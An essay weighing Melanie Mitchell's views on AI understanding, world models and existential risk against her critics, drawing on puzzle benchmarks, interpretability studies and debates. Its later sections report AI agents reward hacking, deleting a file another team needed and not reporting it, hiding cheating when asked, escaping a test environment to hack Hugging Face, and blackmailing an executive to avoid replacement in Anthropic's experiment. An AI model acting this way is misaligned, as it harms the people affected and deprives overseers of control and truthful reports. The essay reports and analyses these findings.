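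The pattern reversed when the puzzles were given as images. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but completed only 29% of the grids correctly, even with code to help, so judging it by its answers alone would have underestimated its ability to find the rules.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. People saw pictures while the models read digits, and nobody has checked whether people given the digits would take the same shortcuts. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were also missing or too unclear to classify. Multiplying the figures shows that o3 got both the grid and the intended rule right on about 55% of all the puzzles, and people on between 54% and 68%. The gap, if there is one, could be quite small.

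Beger and colleagues also ran a control on the older ARC puzzles that ConceptARC is based on. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "#", which leaves the logic of every puzzle unchanged. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. Its performance evidently depended partly on the familiar digits, perhaps because it had been trained on such puzzles. But it kept more than four-fifths of its score, so most of its success didn't depend on them.

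The symbol swap is an example of how Mitchell wants the whole field to test what AI systems can do. She has six principles for this. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in a fluent machine. They should doubt their favourite hypotheses and run control experiments, vary the test items to see whether an ability survives, and investigate how a system gets its results. They should also distinguish performance from competence, and they should study failures and publish negative results.

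Mitchell illustrated the need for controls with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces, and failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. She told Quanta Magazine about a similar case in AI, where a system answered questions about scientific diagrams just as readily when it wasn't shown the diagrams.

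All of this is good scientific practice and doesn't assume that machines will fail. Mitchell also says that benchmark results often don't hold up in the real world, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026). Her group's puzzle study can't show how often that happens, because it compares one artificial test with another.

The models in that study are now several generations old. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. Two of its authors are members of Mitchell's group. The researchers tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't show what the strongest systems can do. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93%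 of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack the robustness Mitchell asked for in 2021, because they don't apply rules consistently. But requiring ten out of ten is a harsh standard. A solver that understood every rule but slipped on one grid in ten would pass only about 35% of the puzzles. The average of 63% suggests that Qwen's errors are more than occasional slips, but it is hard to tell how much more without looking inside the model.

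### Looking for a world model

A world model is a system's internal representation of how things are arranged and affect one another, which it can use to predict what will happen. In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley that a mind needs something like a world model to deal with new situations, and that she didn't think language models "yet have that kind of capacity". Four months later she said she was surprised by how far training on human data had taken AI.

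These statements are compatible, because one is about what the models can do and the other is about how they do it. But she has partly changed her position since 2021, when she thought GPT-3's nonsense was enough to show that it had no rich model inside. She now says that AI systems contain "emergent computations that are not easy to find, but they're there", and the dispute is about what those computations are.

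The best-known evidence against her view comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as GPT-3 only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a second program that could work out from the network's internal activity which pieces stood on which squares. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The network was evidently using an internal representation of the board, not just repeating common sequences of moves.

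Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, but there is some evidence from ordinary language models too. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate map coordinates of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 models, which were trained only on text.

Mondorf and colleagues also measured whether Qwen's internal states were more alike for puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, than for puzzles that needed different ones. In the middle layers, this was true in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure barely fell when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so appearance alone doesn't explain the result. The internal states grouped much less strongly by concepts such as "inside and outside". Unlike Li's group, they didn't change the internal states to see whether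 the answers would change, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

In February 2025 Mitchell wrote a two-part post on the evidence for and against world models in language models. Part of the disagreement is about how compact a world model has to be. She and Krakauer describe human understanding in terms of "highly compressed, causally based models", like Newton's account of the planets. Later work on the Othello network suggested that it tracks the board with a large collection of local rules instead. It does still track the board, and people's everyday knowledge of the world may not be so compact either.

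The Othello result refutes the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can't form a model of what the sequences describe. It doesn't show that today's language models have good models of physical objects or people, and Mitchell may be right that theirs are patchy. She told Quanta Magazine that chatbots can write a coherent short story and then fail "in weird ways" when she and her collaborators ask questions about it. She doesn't think real understanding is a single thing; a philosopher who spoke at her institute divided understanding into 25 types. She hopes the next five years will bring progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, so that researchers can predict a system's mistakes.

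## Whether a superintelligent machine could lack common sense and human values

Suppose engineers do build a machine that understands the world at least as well as people do. Mitchell thinks such a machine would also have common sense, including a sense that human life matters to humans. Her argument, put together from the podcast and the paper, goes roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence depends on emotion, culture and social life.
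2. A machine could reach that kind of intelligence only by growing up, in some sense, among people.
3. It would acquire values and objectives as it grew up.
4. So a superintelligence that kills people to cut emissions makes no sense, because a machine with so little idea of what matters wouldn't be superintelligent.

Only the claim about human intelligence has much research behind it. Even there, Mitchell writes that human intelligence "seems to be a strongly integrated system" and that it is "not at all clear" whether anyone could separate its parts, which is weaker than saying nobody could. She told Harris that she suspected socialisation was needed, and she presented the step about values as a belief. Yet she was surer of her conclusion than of these steps, saying of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, "I just don't believe that at all".

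Language models make it hard to say what growing up among people would mean for a machine. They have no childhood, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Either that counts as growing up in a culture, and a machine can do it without a body, family or friends, or these models have become quite capable without growing up in one. Mitchell still holds a version of the view. She told Riley in March 2026 that human generality comes more from "our social embedding" than from individual intelligence.

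Harris writes in his summary that Mitchell argues intelligent machines would pick up ethics and "would therefore likely be safe". On air, though, she said they would absorb "their own values and their own objectives". She compared this to raising children, who need autonomy and don't just wait to imitate their parents. But parents can't choose what their children will end up wanting, so the comparison gives little reason to expect a machine to share our values, even if it suggests the machine would have some.

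### King Midas and the badly raised machine

Harris answered the climate example with the story of King Midas. He argued that when a capable system pushes a single measure as far as it can, most possible solutions are catastrophic for people. Mitchell conceded the point and offered Bitcoin's energy use as a human parallel. She added that machines already cause this kind of harm, as in the stock market's "flash crash", when automated trading helped send prices plunging within minutes.

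The Bitcoin example supports Harris's view better than Mitchell's. The people who designed Bitcoin grew up in human society and presumably had ordinary common sense, but may still have missed the environmental harm. A superintelligence should be better at foreseeing side effects, but that only helps if it cares about them.

Mitchell still objected on different grounds. She didn't think people would build a superintelligent AI and "just unleash this on the world" with the power to destroy everything. That prediction depends on how careful people will be, not on whether intelligence brings good values.

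Harris then raised sociopaths, giving Hitler as an example of someone bright who didn't relate to others as he should. Mitchell rejected the comparison. She said sociopaths have emotions, grew up among other people and have "some kind of deficit", though they can function well in society, be fairly intelligent and cause great damage. But this describes an intelligent, socialised mind with bad values, which is what Harris was asking about.

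He also asked whether caring for others was the part of socialisation that mattered. She said it was more about understanding them, which means knowing their goals and motives and being able to predict what they will do. Someone can have that ability without caring about others, as a swindler does. She thought a badly raised superintelligence was possible but distant. By that point they disagreed about how likely such a machine is and when it might arrive, and no longer about whether the idea makes sense.

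### Knowing human values and having them

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, thought the dispute was partly about the meaning of "intelligent". In *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, he suggests that Russell uses the word for a system that can steer the future towards many different goals, while Mitchell uses it for something closer to being friendly or helpful. Flint found her usage reasonable. People might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursues a short-sighted goal very effectively, but they might happily use the word for a dog or horse that responds to them, even though the animal hardly steers the future. A paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent in Mitchell's sense, but it could still turn the planet into paperclips, and Flint wished the two had debated that possibility.

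He is right that a definition can't make anyone safer. But Mitchell also made a factual claim, that a machine couldn't get Russell's kind of intelligence without much of her kind. If she is right, nobody could build the paperclip maximiser.

Her critics mostly reply that a machine would need to know about human values but wouldn't need to adopt them. In *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, the LessWrong reviewer accepts that a dangerous paperclip maximiser would need a fairly accurate model of the world, but denies that it would have to take on human values. A commenter there gives the example of a chess program with plenty of computing power whose goal is to protect its pawns, even if it loses the king. It would play cleverly towards a goal that any chess player would find silly. A commenter on Flint's post compares the machine to a person who knows exactly what their parents wanted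 them to want but sticks with their own desires.

In the EA Forum discussion, Richard Ngo granted nearly all of Mitchell's premises. He agreed that early descriptions of AI as "purely rational" were misguided, and thought that advanced systems might well have emotions, cultural biases, a sense of self and common sense. But he said these traits would not determine the systems' goals, because sociopaths have all of them and nobody would want sociopaths to have superhuman intelligence.

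I think this reply succeeds against the argument as Mitchell stated it. On the podcast she complained that Russell's machine would have no "sense that human life is valuable to humans", but a machine could know that as a fact about humans and still kill them. The same comment under the LessWrong review suggests she may have had a better argument in mind. People produce the training data, so it may be very hard to make a machine that wants only paperclips, with no other human values mixed in. This argument is about how engineers build AI, and it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

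### The second Munk debate

Mitchell made the case again in June 2023, when she and Yann LeCun debated Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and 33% disagreed. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. The result first shown was 61% to 39%, but the debate's page later gave 64% to 36%.

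Mitchell and LeCun therefore won, under the debate's rule that the side that gains votes wins. But nobody has said how many people answered the email, and a shift of three or four points could easily be due to differences in who replied. Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds.

According to the post's author, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, Mitchell considered the probability of existential risk negligible, said that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what people really want, and thought AI wouldn't make existing threats from malicious people much worse. That last view is a change from 2021, when she agreed with Harris that malicious use could end in disaster.

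Steven Byrnes, another worried AI safety researcher, wrote an analysis of where the speakers had talked past each other and what might change Mitchell's mind. He thinks "common sense" covers both facts about the world, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and judgements about how to act, such as that it's bad to murder your friend and take his things. High-functioning sociopaths know both but aren't moved by the judgements. Byrnes expects the same of advanced AI unless researchers find new technical ideas to prevent it.

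He also objected to her confidence about dates. He agreed with her that language models were a dead end, but other researchers were already working on causal reasoning, built-in physical intuition and embodied learning, so he didn't see how anyone could be 99% sure that human-level AI was more than thirty years away. And thirty years is soon enough to plan for, as people do with climate change and pensions. This argument has held up better than either her position or his own view of language models.

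Mitchell complained that the risk had no scientific grounding. Byrnes replied by imagining that astronomers could see a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth. Nobody would call the danger negligible just because there was no tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do. The comparison assumes a threat that is already visible, whereas in 2023 nobody could point to a superintelligence. But it does show that a risk can be serious before anyone knows how to calculate it.

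### Cheating by AI agents

Today's chatbots handle the climate example much as Mitchell would expect. If someone asks for a plan to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, a current model will discuss clean energy, forests and ways to remove carbon from the air, without needing to be told that people should survive. These systems have learned from human writing what people assume when they make such a request, so Russell's picture of a literal-minded machine with one fixed objective fits them poorly.

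Their behavior is less reassuring when they work as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. Developers use the term reward hacking for cases where a system gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the startup launched in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

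OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan's figures don't show whether values come with intelligence. Someone on Mitchell's side could argue that they do, because better models cheat less, but developers also train their models against cheating, some harder than others, and that could also explain the difference. The figures also don't show what the agents knew. The agent that deleted the file may have failed to work out that the other team needed it.

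The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same problem in its own tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. That looks like concealment, though models also give false accounts of their actions when they have nothing to hide.

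Cleaner evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained models to write code with security holes. The models then began giving violent or malicious answers to unrelated questions, according to Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*. The extra training changed their conduct but presumably left their knowledge of what people value much the same, which is what the critics said could happen.

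This result could also support Mitchell's view, because she has always said that the parts of a mind are entangled, and one bad habit spread to everything else. InternetUA reports a similar finding from Anthropic in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to worse kinds of misbehaviour. The entanglement may be real, but it can spread bad conduct as easily as good.

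Recent events count against her assumption that people wouldn't simply let a dangerous system loose. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment, without anyone deciding to release them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A month later, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Neither incident came close to threatening humanity, but the Hugging Face break-in resembles the Midas story on a small scale, because the agents were after a good score and got at it in a way their developers hadn't wanted.

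### Role-play and motives

Mitchell acknowledges that AI systems behave badly, and she explains why in *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, a July 2025 column for *Science* that also appeared in Chinese as *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎* (Mitchell, 2025). Her main example is an experiment by Anthropic, whose testers told models to play "Alex", an AI at an imaginary company with the goal of making American industry more competitive. Alex learns from the company's email that the chief executive is having an affair and plans to replace Alex with a system that has a more global outlook. By Mitchell's account, the models threatened him in almost all the tests.

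Mitchell thinks the models were continuing a story, not acting out of fear of being shut down. Their training data includes many stories about AI systems that attack people to save themselves, and the testers' prompt supplied the hero, the threat and the means of blackmail. She attributes chatbots' flattery and made-up results to the way developers adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers. People prefer agreeable, encouraging answers, so the models learn to invent something when the honest answer would disappoint.

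Anthropic has since found some support for this. IFLScience reports that Anthropic's model was slightly more likely to attempt blackmail when testers gave it a pseudonym such as "Alex", and that the company blames science fiction in the training data.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who worked on the experiment, accepts most of Mitchell's explanation but draws a different lesson from it. He argues that a language model is always predicting what should come next, whether it behaves well or badly, and that nobody can be sure it never treats ordinary use as fiction. Anthropic had trained its models not to behave badly even in far-fetched situations, and the training failed. The blackmail also continued when the testers removed the goal about American industry. Hubinger cautions that the scenario was unrealistic and didn't show what the models would do in real use.

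One critic of the experiment rewrote it as an ordinary change of software supplier. In 30 runs, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail about once but tried to undermine the change in roughly half, which the critic found more alarming than the original. He then removed a line telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the results were very different. Thirty runs aren't many, but this fits Mitchell's view that the prompt sets the role.

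Her account of role-play doesn't fit her rejection of orthogonality, however. If she is right about role-play, the same network, with the same knowledge of people, can be a considerate assistant or a blackmailer depending on a few lines of text. This is very close to Bostrom's claim. And Russell's argument requires only that the machine act in ways that protect its objective, not that it be afraid or malicious.

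Mitchell's complaint to Riley about talk of "devious" and "scheming" machines is fair as a complaint about evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes the same complaint at greater length. It compares research on AI scheming with attempts, from the 1960s on, to teach apes human language, and criticises the methods behind many of the claims. But someone who receives a blackmail email has the same problem whether or not the sender has desires. Mitchell seems to agree, because her column ends by endorsing the view that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents.

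### The dangers Mitchell put first

In 2021 Mitchell worried much more about existing dangers, from fake media to autonomous weapons, than about superintelligence. Five years later she told Riley that many of the old fears about AI had come true. She was thinking especially of Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA and warned decades ago that people would see human qualities in computers, trust them too much and hand over control to them.

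She had little faith that the law could deal with any of this. She told Harris that European data protection law requires an explanation when an algorithm makes a decision that affects someone's life, such as whether they get a loan. But the only explanation available from a network with a billion parameters is the parameters themselves, and what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking. Someone had proposed an agency to approve algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, but she thought that testing them properly would take "a lot of breakthroughs". The lawmakers she had watched in Congress were "scratching their heads". She expected universities to adapt faster, by teaching computer scientists about the social effects of their work, which her own education had almost completely left out.

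By the 2023 debate, Mitchell was arguing that even talking about existential risk was a dangerous distraction from harms such as misinformation and bias. Harris had partly conceded this two years earlier, when he said that worrying about existential risk does pull resources away from current problems. Byrnes disagreed, writing that by the same logic climate change distracts from obesity, obesity distracts from something else, and so on forever. He did acknowledge that a donor can't give the same money twice and a researcher has only one career. But choosing between causes means asking how likely each danger is and how bad it would be, and calling one a distraction doesn't answer either question.

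I find Byrnes more convincing here, partly because the two sets of worries need many of the same remedies. In 2021 Mitchell wanted researchers to make AI systems more robust, more transparent and easier to verify, and in 2025 she wanted people to keep control of AI agents. Someone who shared all of Russell's fears would want these things too.
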